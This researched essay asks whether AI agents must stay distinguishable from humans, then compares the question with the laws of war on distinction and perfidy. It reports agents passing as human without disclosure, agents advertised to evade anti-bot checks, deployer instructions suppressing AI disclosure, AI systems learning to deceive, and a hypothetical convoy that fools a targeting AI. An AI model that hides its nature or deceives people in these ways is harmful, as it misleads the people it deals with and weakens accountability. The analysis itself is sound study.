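# Should AI agents be required to remain distinguishable from humans?

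## What would the requirement ask of an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, such as writing to people, buying, negotiating or moving through a physical space. Many people who deal with AI agents now mistake them for humans, and people disagree about whether the law should prevent this. Some favour a general disclosure duty, which would legally require telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. Others would ban only harmful deception, and some doubt that either rule would work.

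*Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman* (Landymore, 2026) relays a report by the broadcaster WRAL about Laura Mack, a North Carolina tenant who owed $4,000 in rent and emailed her leasing office about paying late. An AI agent called Olivia wrote the replies, which asked what date would suit her, agreed to November 30, and said it was sorry about the hole in her bathroom ceiling. The emails ended "Best regards, Colony Townhome Apartments". Days later, Mack received an eviction notice. When she confronted the office, she says, a leasing agent told her that Olivia was an AI and had granted the extension by mistake. She has gone to court to try to reverse the eviction.

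Something similar happened by text message in Toronto a few months earlier. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* (2026), which drew on reporting by CBC News, describes a customer who agreed with "Quinn" to sell his car back to a BMW dealership for $27,162.79. An employee then phoned to say that Quinn was a chatbot and the offer was not valid. The chatbot had apparently confused the customer's loan balance with the value of the car, which the dealership put nearer $20,000. The dealership honoured the offer after CBC got in touch. In both cases the person found out only because somebody wanted to cancel the deal, and might otherwise never have known.

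The operator of an AI agent is the person or firm that runs it and gains from what it does. The principal is the person or firm it acts for. The dealership appears to have been both operator and principal. But with CarEdge, a company whose AI agent haggles with car dealers by email and text, the company is the operator and the car buyer is the principal. Fortune (2025) gave the company's own count of more than 10,000 uses. By May 2026, the trade newsletter Dealership Guy (2026) was reporting more than 100,000 negotiations between CarEdge's agent and humans. It also reported that the general manager of a Subaru dealership in Salt Lake City used the agent on his own sales staff without telling them, and they spent four hours working on the deal.

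An AI agent passes when people take it for a human, whether because of its silence, a false statement or its human-like design. Passing does not require a plan to deceive. Olivia's messages should normally have carried an AI label, and for some reason Mack's did not.

A rule's reach depends on what counts as an AI agent, and researchers often define the term more narrowly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, included only products that could work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things in their environment through software tools, and adapt to new tasks. Quinn, a chatbot that only handles car buybacks, would probably fail the last requirement, so a disclosure law that used this definition could miss it.

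### Four demands

"Distinguishable" can mean several things, and an AI agent can satisfy one meaning while failing another.

The lightest requirement is that an AI agent must not deny being an AI when someone asks. *Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues for a stricter version, in which the agent must answer a direct question explicitly and evasion counts as failure. The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2015) gives an example of evasion in *Turing's Red Flag*. When he asked Apple's assistant Siri whether it was a computer, it replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" its existential status, which would meet the lighter requirement but not the stricter one.

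Gausen and colleagues also limit which questions trigger the duty. The system must answer "Are you a human?" truthfully because the question concerns identity, but it may stay in character when asked "Are you a woman?" or "Are you my girlfriend?" because these concern a role. This protects role-play that users have chosen. It works less well for people who do not know the system is playing a role. Someone who asks a stranger "Are you a woman?" has usually assumed that the stranger is human, so a "yes" from an AI system confirms that mistake.

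An honest answer helps only people who ask, and Mack had no reason to. The next demand is that the AI agent, or whoever deploys it, disclose that it is an AI without being asked. Whether this notice helps depends on its timing and wording. Colony Townhome had told its residents in December 2025 that a new AI agent could handle questions about rent and maintenance, which was little help to someone reading an unlabelled email eleven months later. A renter in California, whose account for SFGate appears in Slashdot's *AI Now Helps Manage 16% of America's Apartments*, corresponded with a helpful "Sofia M." before noticing that one of Sofia's texts included the line "Msgs may be AI or human generated". The line was accurate, but the renter still couldn't tell whether an AI had written that message.

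Staufer and colleagues reviewed 30 products and found no documented practice, for 21 of them, of telling people by default that they are dealing with an AI. They worked from public documents and did not test the products, so some of the 21 may do this without documenting it publicly. Platforms that let businesses build their own agents generally leave disclosure to the business.

A mark is a sign that others can see or read without talking to the AI agent. It might be a label on a chat window, a plate on a vehicle or a code in web traffic. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which visits websites for its users, attaches a cryptographic signature to each request, and the website can check the signature against a published key. None of the other 29 products in the Index did this. Seven of the 30 publish stable identifiers and network addresses that let a website recognise them. These marks are meant for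 machines, so a restaurant owner who receives a booking that ChatGPT Agent made through a web form may see only a name and a time, even though the agent identified itself to the server.

Traceability requires that someone harmed by an AI agent be able to find a responsible person. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) call this "thin" identity, which ties each action of an AI to a human principal. They compare it to the rules requiring banks to identify their customers, and they stress how hard tracing will become because AI agents can copy themselves, split up and vanish.

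Mack's case passes this test easily. She knew which apartment complex she was dealing with but had no notice that a machine was writing. Canadian Auto Dealer's *The buyer brings backup* explains that CarEdge's agent, by contrast, generates a throwaway email address and phone number for each purchase, so the dealer never gets the buyer's real contact details. Even if such an agent disclosed in its first sentence that it was an AI, the dealer could still be unable to reach the buyer. ChatGPT Agent's signature likewise identifies the product but does not by itself identify the user who sent the agent.

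Knowing whom to blame for an AI agent's promises does not settle whether that party must honor them. Jim Burgin, a North Carolina state senator who has proposed a disclosure bill, made a similar distinction after Mack's eviction: "I think notification is one thing, and I think liability is another."

The demands also fall on different firms. The developer of a model has the most influence over how it answers a direct question, while the business that deploys it controls the label and the email signature. This division is the main reason Gausen and colleagues want honest answers built into the model, where a deployer cannot leave them out. At present, deployers can often prevent disclosure. In the group's tests, instructions to conceal the system's nature could suppress it almost entirely.

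### Four ways of passing

The simplest way for an AI agent to pass as human is to not disclose that it is an AI, because people often assume they are dealing with a person. Emails from a leasing office, for example, used to come from someone who worked there. As Gausen and colleagues point out, AI systems are moving from dedicated apps, where everyone knows what they are, into phone lines and messaging services where people expect a human. Design can make the lack of disclosure more misleading, for instance by giving the agent a human name. The same California renter arrived at another building, asked the front desk for "Grace P", the leasing agent who had emailed, and learned that Grace was the AI assistant. Grace may never have claimed to be human.

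An AI agent that says it is human, or confirms it when asked, goes further than one that stays silent about what it is. It violates even the lightest of the four demands. A ban on only harmful deception could more easily cover a false claim than silence, because the claim is a definite statement.

Imitating a particular person is another kind of wrong. Walsh asked in 2015 what would happen if an AI impersonated someone we trust, and Gausen and colleagues list voice cloning for financial fraud among recent incidents. The victim is mistaken about who is calling, and a skilled human mimic could cause the same mistake. The imitation also injures the person whose voice or name is used. A notice that the caller is an AI would prevent most such frauds, but they would still be wrong if the imitator were human.

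An AI agent can also pass as a human user without addressing anyone. Six of the products that Staufer and colleagues examined present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Browser Use, which makes an agent for operating websites, advertises that the agent gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human". Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Discussing sites that ask bots to stay out, Perplexity has argued that an AI assistant fetching a page for a user works just as a human assistant would. Walsh gave online poker as an example of the same problem, since sites ban bots, which never tire and compute odds accurately, and most players would want to know if they were facing one.

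When an AI agent passes as human in a crowd, nobody asks whether it is an AI, so a duty to answer honestly achieves nothing. A spoken introduction doesn't help either, because nobody is listening for it. Only a mark identifying the agent as an AI, or a traceable account, would help. A rule written for chatbots could fail to cover this kind of passing.

### Earlier versions of the demand

The demand predates today's AI agents. In September 2010, two British research councils, one for engineering and the physical sciences and one for the arts and humanities, brought together academics and others to discuss robotics. The group drafted five rules, which went online in 2011 and were formally published in *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016). The group addressed the rules to the people who design, sell and use robots, reasoning that a robot is a tool and cannot bear responsibility.

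Rule 4 says that robots "should not be designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and that "their machine nature should be transparent". The drafters were thinking of robot toys and companions, whose makers might invent needs for the robot and charge the family for them. They accepted that a robot may sometimes give an impression of real intelligence, as long as anyone dealing with it can "lift the curtain" and find out what it is. They called this the hardest rule to word, and left open whether every robot should carry a visible barcode or have an entry in a public register.

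Rule 5 covers traceability. Its plain-language version is "It should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot." The drafters modeled this on the British register of car keepers, noting that dogs and cats need no registered owner.

Bryson (2016), in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, recalled that the point about deception came from the participants, not the councils. The academics were strikingly united in seeing the greatest moral hazard in robots' charisma and people's eagerness to identify with them. This worry is narrower than the one Mack's case raises. It concerns people who can see the robot but misjudge what it can do, whereas Mack did not know a machine was involved.

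Walsh's October 2015 paper addresses that second mistake. It proposes a "Turing Red Flag law", named after Alan Turing, whose test was whether a machine could pass for human in conversation, and after an 1865 British act that required a person with a red flag to walk ahead of every motor vehicle. Designers would have to make an autonomous system "unlikely to be mistaken for anything besides" what it is, and the system would have to "identify itself at the start of any interaction with another agent". Walsh offered this as a summary of intent and left the legal drafting, including a definition of "autonomous system", to others.

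The other agent in that wording may itself be an AI. Walsh's example was a bot negotiating to buy a car. The bot's owner would want it to be able to distinguish a person from a dealer's bot. The proposal also covers driverless cars, which might carry distinctive plates or a flashing magenta light. A later summary in *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) includes only machines that people might mistake for humans, so it is narrower than the original proposal.

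Walsh conceded that AI systems that pretend to be human might make for better interactive fiction and, more controversially, better companions for the elderly. The 1865 act restricted motor vehicles more than safety required, which benefited the railways, and Parliament withdrew it three decades later. Walsh thought that society might likewise repeal a Turing Red Flag law once AI systems had become normal.

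The question reached a wide public in May 2018, when Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that telephones businesses to make appointments. *Google Duplex* (Leviathan and Matias, 2018), the company's announcement of 8 May, said the system was "built to sound natural". Its speech included "hmm"s and "uh"s, partly to signal that it was still processing, and user studies had found that conversations with them sounded more familiar. The announcement promised transparency about "the intent of the call" but made no commitment to disclose that the caller was a machine.

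The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the demonstration "horrifying", objecting to the missing disclosure and the added hesitations. *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off* (Meyer, 2018) quotes her and Google's reply of 10 May, in which the company said it was "designing this feature with disclosure built-in". In a longer extract in TechRadar's *Relax*, Google added that it had stressed transparency "from the beginning", but it had done so only about the purpose of the call.

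By that November, a small group of Google Pixel users in some US cities could have Duplex call restaurants and other businesses for them. Slashdot's *Google Is Being Vague With Disclosure In Early Real-World Duplex Calls* quotes The Verge's description of an early call, in which the system asked "to make a reservation for a client" and said it was calling "from Google". The restaurant learned which firm was responsible, but not who the client was or that the caller was not human.

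None of these texts says much about exceptions, about who must be able to recognise the machine and when, or about what should happen when someone breaks the rule. The law of armed conflict, the international rules on how warring parties may fight, is old and addresses similar questions in detail. It requires fighters to let an enemy tell them from civilians, yet it permits camouflage and many other tricks. Its drafters had to decide which disguises are fair and which endanger the people a disguised fighter imitates. The stakes are usually much lower in a rent extension than on a battlefield, so their answers may not carry over, but they offer a more exact starting point than the general idea that nobody should mistake a machine for a person.

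## How do the laws of war keep fighters distinguishable from civilians?

The law of armed conflict requires fighters to be recognisable and attackers to check whom they are attacking. Most of the detail is in the Third Geneva Convention of 1949, which covers prisoners of war, and Additional Protocol I of 1977, which added to the Geneva Conventions for international conflicts. Most states have joined the Protocol, but the United States has not, partly because it objects to what the Protocol allows guerrillas to do.

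### The attacker's duty and the fighter's duty

Lawyers call the attacker's duty "distinction." Article 48 of the Protocol requires warring parties to distinguish at all times between civilians and combatants, and between civilian property and military targets, and to direct their operations only against combatants and military targets. Jean-Marie Henckaerts, in *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* (2005), classes this as customary law, which binds even states that have not joined the treaty, and finds that it also applies in civil wars. Under other rules on the list, attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is military and to call off the attack if it turns out not to be. Civilians lose their protection if they take a direct part in the fighting, but only for as long as they do so.

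Checking whether someone is a fighter or a civilian achieves little if the two look the same. Fighters therefore have their own duty to be recognisable. Geoffrey Corn, a law professor and former US Army lawyer, calls this duty "passive distinction" in *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (2023). The International Committee of the Red Cross explains in its online casebook that soldiers will spare people who look like civilians only if they can expect those people not to attack them.

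Fighters who disguise themselves as civilians put actual civilians in danger. As Corn describes it, an opponent who is unsure whom to attack will often hold fire, so the disguised fighter gains protection that the law does not grant. But each attack by a disguised fighter makes soldiers less willing to trust civilian clothes, and more likely to shoot civilians by mistake.

Article 4A(2) of the Third Geneva Convention sets four conditions for militias and resistance groups that fight on a state's side. The group must have a responsible commander, wear a fixed sign that others can recognise from a distance, carry its weapons openly, and follow the laws of war. The sign is usually a clearly visible item of clothing, according to the ICRC, and does not have to be a full uniform. Civilians who spontaneously take up arms against an invading army, with no time to organise, need no sign, but they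 must still carry their weapons openly and follow the laws of war.

The four conditions go back to regulations states adopted at The Hague in 1899. Corn doubts that their main purpose then was to protect civilians, since regular armies mostly fought each other away from towns. The drafters more likely wanted to discourage civilians from joining the fighting. As wars moved into populated areas, the conditions became a way to protect civilians.

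### What the fighter gets in return

Being recognisable makes fighters easier to shoot, so the law offers them what Corn calls a quid pro quo. If they accept the extra risk and follow the laws of war, an enemy who captures them must grant them prisoner-of-war status and combatant immunity.

Prisoner-of-war status protects a captive against coercion and guarantees a return home after the fighting ends. Combatant immunity bars the captor from trying the prisoner for lawful acts of war, such as killing enemy soldiers or destroying their equipment, which would be serious crimes under almost any country's ordinary law. The Third Geneva Convention never states this immunity outright, but Corn finds it implied in several articles, including Article 87, which forbids a captor to impose penalties on prisoners that its own troops would not face for the same acts. The custom behind the immunity is much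 older and has roots in medieval chivalry. The immunity has never covered war crimes, so a prisoner who deliberately shot civilians can still stand trial.

Most states hold that fighters who fail to distinguish themselves lose both protections. The captor may then charge them with murder for an attack on soldiers that would have been lawful if they had been in uniform.

According to Corn, the large majority of legal authorities hold that fighting out of uniform does not by itself violate the laws of war, although the United States has tried to prosecute it before military commissions. The law mostly discourages disguise by withdrawing a privilege from fighters who use it, and reserves criminal penalties for narrower conduct.

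#### Do regular soldiers lose their status too?

The Convention lists its four conditions under militias and resistance groups. Article 4A(1), which covers members of a state's regular armed forces, has no such list, and lawyers disagree about what the omission means.

Those who follow the text closely argue that membership of the army is enough, so a soldier captured in jeans is a prisoner of war. Others argue that the drafters saw no need to spell out the conditions for armies, which were by definition organised and uniformed. Corn finds the second reading more logical, since it would be odd to demand more of a militia than of the army that does most of the fighting.

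The American position is unclear. The Defense Department's Law of War Manual and the Army's handbook suggest that membership in the armed forces is enough for prisoner-of-war status. Yet President George W. Bush denied that status to the Taliban's armed forces because they had not met the four conditions.

A US federal court took Bush's side in 2002 in the case of John Walker Lindh, an American who had joined the Taliban before the attacks of September 2001. After the US-backed Northern Alliance captured him, prosecutors charged him with crimes including conspiracy to murder Americans. Lindh argued that Article 4A(1) covered him as a member of a state's army, which would have made him immune from those charges. The court rejected his claim because the Taliban as an organisation did not meet the conditions for combatant immunity. Its fighters appeared to carry their weapons openly, but they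 typically wore no distinctive sign, had no proper command structure and did not observe the laws of war.

The ICRC accepts that it is controversial whether all members of a regular army should lose prisoner-of-war status if the army collectively fails to distinguish itself from civilians. It is firmer that an individual soldier who fails to distinguish himself loses that status on capture, even if the rest of his army is in uniform.

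Some who favour the literal reading propose a compromise in which a disguised soldier would keep prisoner-of-war status but face punishment for fighting out of uniform. Corn replies that this would work only if fighting out of uniform were itself a violation. Since it is not, the soldier could escape punishment.

The bargain has a larger gap in civil wars, now the most common kind of armed conflict. A rebel who wears a uniform takes on the full risk of being recognisable but gains no immunity, and can still be tried for murder or treason, because combatant status does not exist in these wars. According to the ICRC, states do not want to give anyone a right to fight government forces.

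### The exception for guerrillas

Wearing a distinctive sign at all times may be suicidal for resistance fighters in occupied territory. The ICRC traces the argument over this requirement to a conflict of interests between powerful, well-equipped states, which wanted clearly identified opponents, and weaker states, which wanted to be able to keep fighting after an enemy had taken their territory.

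Article 44(3) of the Protocol was the compromise. It generally requires combatants to distinguish themselves from civilians during an attack and during a military operation that prepares for one. Where the nature of the fighting makes this impossible, fighters keep their combatant status if they carry their weapons openly during each engagement and while the enemy can see them deploying for an attack. A guerrilla in such a situation may therefore dress as a civilian, and doing so within these limits is not perfidy, the crime of abusing an enemy's trust in protected status.

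A fighter who hides the rifle even then loses both prisoner-of-war status and immunity. Article 44(4) still requires the captor to treat that fighter as well as a prisoner of war, including at trial.

President Ronald Reagan refused in January 1987 to submit the Protocol for ratification, calling it "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed". He objected that irregular fighters who could pass as civilians for most of the day would put actual civilians in danger. The American military also had a more self-interested reason, which Corn quotes from a 1985 review by the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The United States was unlikely ever to defend its own territory with guerrillas and much more likely to fight against them, so it had little to gain from improving their legal status.

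The Law of War Manual makes a better argument. It treats the duty as a general one that applies before an attack as well as during it, and notes that insignia may matter less during an attack, when a fighter's behaviour identifies him. Insignia are therefore arguably most useful when no attack is under way.

Corn thinks critics exaggerate how much the Protocol gave up. The exception covers limited situations and preserves what he calls a "mandatory minimum" at the moments when an enemy most needs to know whom to attack. He also notes that states that opposed the change have used similar methods. American special forces, for example, disguised themselves as Northern Alliance fighters in Afghanistan in 2001.

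It is unclear whether the exception binds all states. The ICRC is confident that customary law protects fighters who meet the stricter conditions, but not that it protects those who rely on the exception.

### What turns a disguise into perfidy

Article 37 of the Protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. The prohibition has four elements, and it does not cover a disguise that lacks any one of them.

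The deception must lead the enemy to believe that the laws of war either protect him or oblige him to protect someone else. The article's examples are pretending to surrender or to negotiate under a white flag, pretending to be wounded, sick or a civilian, and using the signs or uniforms of the United Nations or a neutral country. A lie about anything else, such as the size of an army, does not count.

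The fighter must also invite the enemy's confidence in that protection. Under the International Criminal Court's version of the crime, which it calls treacherous killing or wounding, the attacker must then make use of this confidence in causing the harm. If a sentry never noticed the man in civilian clothes who shot him from a distance, it is hard to see what trust the man exploited. (Whether anyone can invite the confidence of a machine is a separate problem.)

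Perfidy requires an intent to betray the enemy's confidence, which protects people who wear civilian clothes for other reasons. Corn contrasts two armed men disguised as civilians. One is a pilot who has been shot down and is trying to get home with a pistol under his coat. The other is a fighter who enters a military compound through the main gate carrying concealed weapons. Only the second man's position, close to likely targets, strongly suggests that he intends to exploit the guards' restraint.

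Finally, the deception must have caused a harmful result. Experts dispute how directly, but most think the connection must be close. Michael Bothe and two co-authors, whose commentary Corn cites, describe a fighter who feigns an injury as an early part of an ambush plan. They would not call it perfidy if the deaths come later and do not follow directly from the feigned injury.

Under the result requirement, a disguised soldier who walks up to an enemy and pulls the trigger has not completed perfidy if the rifle jams. Corn argues that this makes little sense, because a soldier who survives by luck will distrust the next civilian just as much as one who saw a comrade die. He wants prosecutors and commanders to pay more attention to attempted perfidy. The International Criminal Court's statute already allows punishment for attempts at any of the crimes it covers.

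The main difficulty is telling when an attempt has begun, because fighters may sometimes lawfully wear civilian clothes until shortly before an attack. Corn would follow Article 44(3) and count only disguises that a fighter maintains immediately before an engagement or while under the enemy's observation. That limit seems sensible, although it would leave much preparation unpunished.

The United States defines the harm element of perfidy more narrowly than the Protocol does. Its manual prohibits using perfidy to kill or wound an enemy but leaves out capture, as does the International Criminal Court's definition. Henckaerts, however, includes capture in the customary rule for both civil and international wars. Corn cites John Dehn's analysis of a Colombian operation in which intelligence operatives deceived guerrillas to free hostages and seize rebel commanders. The operation was probably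 perfidy if capture counts, but a bloodless operation of this kind falls outside the prohibition if only death and injury count.

### Ruses, spies and the red cross

Deceiving the enemy is otherwise a normal part of war. Article 37 expressly permits ruses and gives camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation as examples. The law can tolerate a trick such as building fake tanks because it is meant to cause a military mistake and doesn't make the enemy less willing to spare civilians or accept surrenders afterwards.

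Wearing the enemy's uniform is not perfidy, because enemy soldiers are lawful targets and the wearer therefore claims no legal protection. The Protocol still bans it during attacks and where it would shield or assist military operations. Henckaerts lists the improper use of an enemy's flag, insignia or uniform as a separate violation.

A spy gathers information secretly or under false pretences in territory the enemy controls. A soldier who does this in uniform is not legally a spy. States have always spied, and spying is not a war crime. But a soldier caught spying has no right to prisoner-of-war status, and the captor may punish him under its own law, though only after a trial. Under the Hague Regulations, a spy who rejoins his own army and is captured later is a prisoner of war and cannot be punished for the earlier spying.

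The rules on the red cross, red crescent and other protective emblems are much stricter. Article 38 of the Protocol bans their improper use without requiring proof of intent to betray, a deceived enemy or harm. An army that paints a red cross on an ammunition truck breaks the rule even if no enemy sees the truck. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Perfidy* notes that perfidious use of an emblem is a war crime.

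This strictness makes sense because a soldier can often judge a person in civilian clothes by what that person is doing, but has to decide about an ambulance from far away and in seconds. The emblem is only useful if soldiers can trust it without checking. The white flag and the United Nations emblem also have rules against misuse that are separate from the ban on perfidy.

### Hiding behind civilians

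A fighter can exploit civilians without pretending to be one. Article 51(7) of the Protocol forbids using the presence or movements of civilians to make a place immune from attack, or to shield, assist or obstruct military operations. It also forbids parties from directing civilians' movements for these purposes. A soldier in full uniform is using human shields if he fires from the roof of an occupied apartment block, counting on the families below to deter a response.

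Intent matters here as well. Armies fight in cities for many reasons, and being near civilians does not prove that they plan to hide behind them. Even without such a plan, each side has a weaker duty under the customary rules that Henckaerts lists. It must avoid placing military targets in or near densely populated areas, to the extent feasible, and take feasible precautions to protect the civilians under its control.

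Under Article 51(8), one side's violation does not release the other from its obligations towards civilians, so the people in the apartment block do not lose their protection because a gunman is on the roof. The attacker must still take precautions and give an effective warning if circumstances permit, and must not go ahead if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

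Critics could fairly say that this rule rewards using civilians as shields, since an army that respects it will sometimes let the gunman go. But dropping the rule would be worse for the civilians he is using, because one side could then strip civilians of their protection just by standing next to them.

### Example: one soldier, four situations

The rules are easier to compare when applied to the same person. Suppose a soldier's unit retreats from a town and leaves her behind, and the enemy now occupies the town.

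*She hides.* The soldier changes into civilian clothes and stays with a family to avoid capture. She is not preparing an attack, so she violates neither Article 44(3) nor the ban on perfidy. She is still a combatant, and the enemy may attack her if they recognise her. If they capture her, the Protocol supports her claim to be a prisoner of war, though a state that expects soldiers to wear a distinctive sign at all times might contest that claim.

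Suppose a soldier walks past an enemy checkpoint every day, claiming to be a cleaner, and sends its position to her own army. If the guards catch her doing this, she loses any right to prisoner-of-war status and can be tried as a spy, but she has not committed a war crime. If uniformed troops then use her information to shell the checkpoint and kill two guards, she has contributed to their deaths, but Corn considers that kind of link too weak to prove perfidy.

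One morning she walks up to the checkpoint with a pistol in her bag. The guards take her for a civilian and let her approach, and she shoots one of them. This is perfidy, because all four elements are now present: she feigned civilian status, the guards relied on it, she meant to exploit their trust, and a guard is dead or wounded. If the pistol had jammed, this would have been attempted perfidy at most. If she had forced the guard to surrender at gunpoint, she would have violated Article 37 but not the American version of the rule.

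The answer also changes if she carries a rifle openly from the moment the guards can see her. In an occupied town, the exception for guerrillas might then cover her even though she is wearing civilian clothes.

*She fires from a clinic.* The soldier runs into a crowded clinic and shoots at her pursuers from a window. If she chose the building because they would hesitate to fire at patients, she is using the patients as human shields. The clinic can lose its special protection, normally after a warning, because she is fighting from it, but the patients are still protected. Her pursuers may shoot back at her. Before doing anything that could kill the people around her, they have to weigh that harm against the advantage of stopping one shooter. Destroying the building would almost certainly be excessive.

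If she had instead hung a red cross flag on an ordinary house and fired from there, she would have misused the emblem, whether or not her pursuers believed it.

### How often does anyone face trial?

Corn writes that prosecutors rarely allege perfidy. A recent Finnish case was close to a perfidy prosecution, and it shows how many problems can arise before a conviction.

On 5 September 2014, two vehicles carrying at least 26 Ukrainian soldiers approached a checkpoint in the Luhansk region. According to the charges in Helsinki District Court's *Judgment R 706/2024/11203* (2025), Russian-backed fighters from a group called Rusich had put up a Ukrainian flag there, so the soldiers believed their own side still held it. When the vehicles stopped, the fighters opened fire with rifles and a thermobaric rocket, killing 22 Ukrainians and wounding four. Prosecutors accused Voislav Torden, a Russian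 they described as the group's deputy commander, of helping to lead the attack and firing a machine gun.

They charged him with killing in an ambush that misused the Ukrainian flag, but did not call it perfidy. This fits the treaty, because soldiers who see their own flag expect comrades, whom the laws of war do not protect from attack.

Torden denied everything. His defence argued that Rusich never had the flag, that no photograph or video showed it, and that witnesses first mentioned it in new interviews almost ten years after the battle. According to T4P's *Voislav Torden Case*, the District Court sentenced him to life in March 2025 on four other charges but acquitted him of the flag ambush, which it considered unproven.

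The appeal court reached nearly the opposite result in August 2026. It found the ambush under a false flag proven but threw out the charge of shooting wounded soldiers for lack of evidence, according to Meduza's *Finnish court reduces Russian neo-Nazi Voislav Torden’s sentence in Ukraine war crimes* (2026). Torden's sentence fell to twelve and a half years, which covers more than the false-flag ambush. LB.ua's *Finnish Court Sentences Russian Fighter to 12 Years and Six Months* (2026) reports that the court also found that he had shared a degrading photograph of a dead soldier and announced that Rusich would take no prisoners.

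Torden was convicted twelve years after the ambush, and only because he happened to be in Finland, which refused to extradite him because of conditions in Ukrainian prisons. Finnish investigators then took part in 13 interviews in Ukraine, and witnesses testified by video link. Few states would put this much work into prosecuting a crime committed in another country's war.

American prosecutors charged Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri with perfidy over the 2000 bombing of the warship USS Cole, in which the attackers approached in what looked like a harmless civilian boat. The case spent more than a decade in pretrial proceedings before a military commission at Guantánamo Bay.

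More often, prosecutors can bring a simpler case against a disguised fighter who has lost combatant immunity. They can charge a killing as murder without proving what the victim believed or whether the killer meant to betray that belief. In *Ex parte Quirin* (1942), the US Supreme Court allowed a military commission to try German saboteurs who had landed in the United States and discarded their uniforms. The Court treated them as unlawful combatants, who could be punished for the acts that made their fighting unlawful. Lindh, by contrast, faced ordinary federal charges.

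Few perfidy cases have gone to trial, so basic questions remain open. Corn notes that it is still unclear how directly the deception must lead to the harm, and whether someone who helps with the deception but does not inflict the harm can be guilty as an accomplice.

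## When does a machine's disguise break the laws of war?

The rules on perfidy assume that both the deceiver and the deceived are people. The deceived must trust the deceiver, who must intend to betray that trust. Armies now use target-recognition software and uncrewed vehicles, so either party may be a machine.

### Whose intent counts?

In her August 2025 article *Perfidious Warfare and AI Systems*, the legal scholar Dora Velenczei points out that perfidy depends on belief, confidence and trust. Lawyers have generally taken these to require a conscious mind that can form intentions, which AI systems lack. She mentions research in which AI systems learned to deceive people, but creating a false impression is not the same as intending to betray a legal protection.

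If that is right, a machine cannot commit perfidy, but the people behind it still can. Velenczei later wrote the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) with Samuel White and Jonathan Kwik. They would hold the people who designed, deployed or directed the system responsible if those people meant to exploit legal protections.

When lawyers assess disguised devices simpler than AI agents, they already don't consider whether the device itself has any intent. *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* (Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis, 2015) mentions the reported killing of the Hezbollah leader Imad Mughniyah in Damascus in 2008 by a bomb hidden in what looked like a civilian vehicle. Lawyers disagree about whether disguising a weapon like this is perfidy, but not because of any dispute about the bomb's own intent.

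Identifying who is responsible is harder when a system has learned to deceive without instructions. A state could also falsely describe a planned deception as an unforeseen result of training. White, Kwik and Velenczei think that testing such a claim would probably require forensic access to the system and knowledge of earlier design choices. An enemy will rarely get either during a war. They limit their argument to deliberate deception and leave open whether recklessness should be enough to blame someone who deploys a system that could discover such tactics.

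#### Deepfakes

A deepfake is a realistic but false image, video or recording made with AI. It raises fewer doubts about intent, because a person is using AI as a tool to fool other people.

In *Deepfakes and the Geneva Conventions*, Akkuş (2025) gives the example of a fake video that shows a unit surrendering. If the enemy stops firing and the unit then attacks, this could be perfidy. A simulated medical evacuation or a false distress call from civilians could also be perfidy if it leads the enemy to lower its guard before an attack. Many other deepfakes would be lawful ruses, since Article 37 of Additional Protocol I expressly permits misinformation.

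Another of Akkuş's examples of perfidy is a fake video in which a commander orders troops into a position where the enemy can kill or capture them. This example is less convincing, because the troops think they are obeying their own commander, not that the laws of war protect them or oblige them to spare anyone. The video looks like a lawful ruse, regardless of how many of them die.

#### Machines that look like something else

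Disguising a drone as a bird is probably lawful. Animals have no special protection in war, so Henderson and colleagues, who were legal officers in the Australian forces, see no legal ban on such a disguise. They would treat an underwater vehicle that looks like a fish similarly, as something close to camouflage. They distinguish between deliberately inviting the enemy's confidence in a protected status and merely taking advantage of the enemy's failure to notice a threat.

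Military aircraft must carry markings that show their nationality and military character. The three authors think this rule also applies to uncrewed aircraft, though they concede that nobody could read a marking on a three-gram drone in flight. Land vehicles don't need markings, but they must not carry false ones.

They suggest a new rule that land machines with a broadly human shape should wear a uniform or another fixed sign recognisable from a distance whenever a soldier would have to. An unmarked machine would endanger civilians, because enemy troops who had met such machines might start shooting at people who resembled them.

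### Can a machine be the victim?

White, Kwik and Velenczei describe a hypothetical convoy that approaches an army's positions at dusk. Its signals and movements match those of a medical convoy, so an AI surveillance system recommends holding fire. A second system, which controls the weapons, accepts the recommendation. Minutes later, the uncrewed convoy releases attack drones that cause human casualties. The convoy deceived the defenders' software without anyone on their side misreading a flag or an emblem.

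The authors call this "AI-to-AI perfidy" and define it by four conditions:

1. One side simulates a sign of protected status that a machine can read.
2. It designs the deception to exploit the way the enemy's AI system recognises such signs, whether or not a person would also be fooled.
3. The deception makes the enemy's system comply with the law, for example by withholding fire.
4. The deceiver exploits that compliance to harm human beings.

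The last condition excludes much of what machines do to each other. As Henderson and colleagues note, the ban on perfidy does not cover destroying military property. If the false convoy had destroyed only uncrewed vehicles, it would not have committed perfidy, although it might have broken the separate rules on protective signs. This gap will grow if machines replace more of the soldiers at the front.

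#### The missing confidence

Article 37 uses the phrase "inviting the confidence of an adversary", but software that classifies a convoy as medical has no confidence in anyone. It calculates from its inputs that the vehicles are probably medical and then applies a rule.

In 2025, Velenczei thought this made it very difficult, and perhaps impossible, for an autonomous system to be the victim of perfidy under current understandings of the law. A remotely operated weapon was less of a problem, because the enemy would be deceiving its human operator. She discussed an example from the lawyer William Boothby, in which an enemy misuses a white flag to fool a weapon programmed to hold fire when it detects one. On a strict reading, fooling the weapon this way would not be perfidy, but fooling a soldier standing next to it could be. Both would still break the separate rule against misusing a white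 flag.

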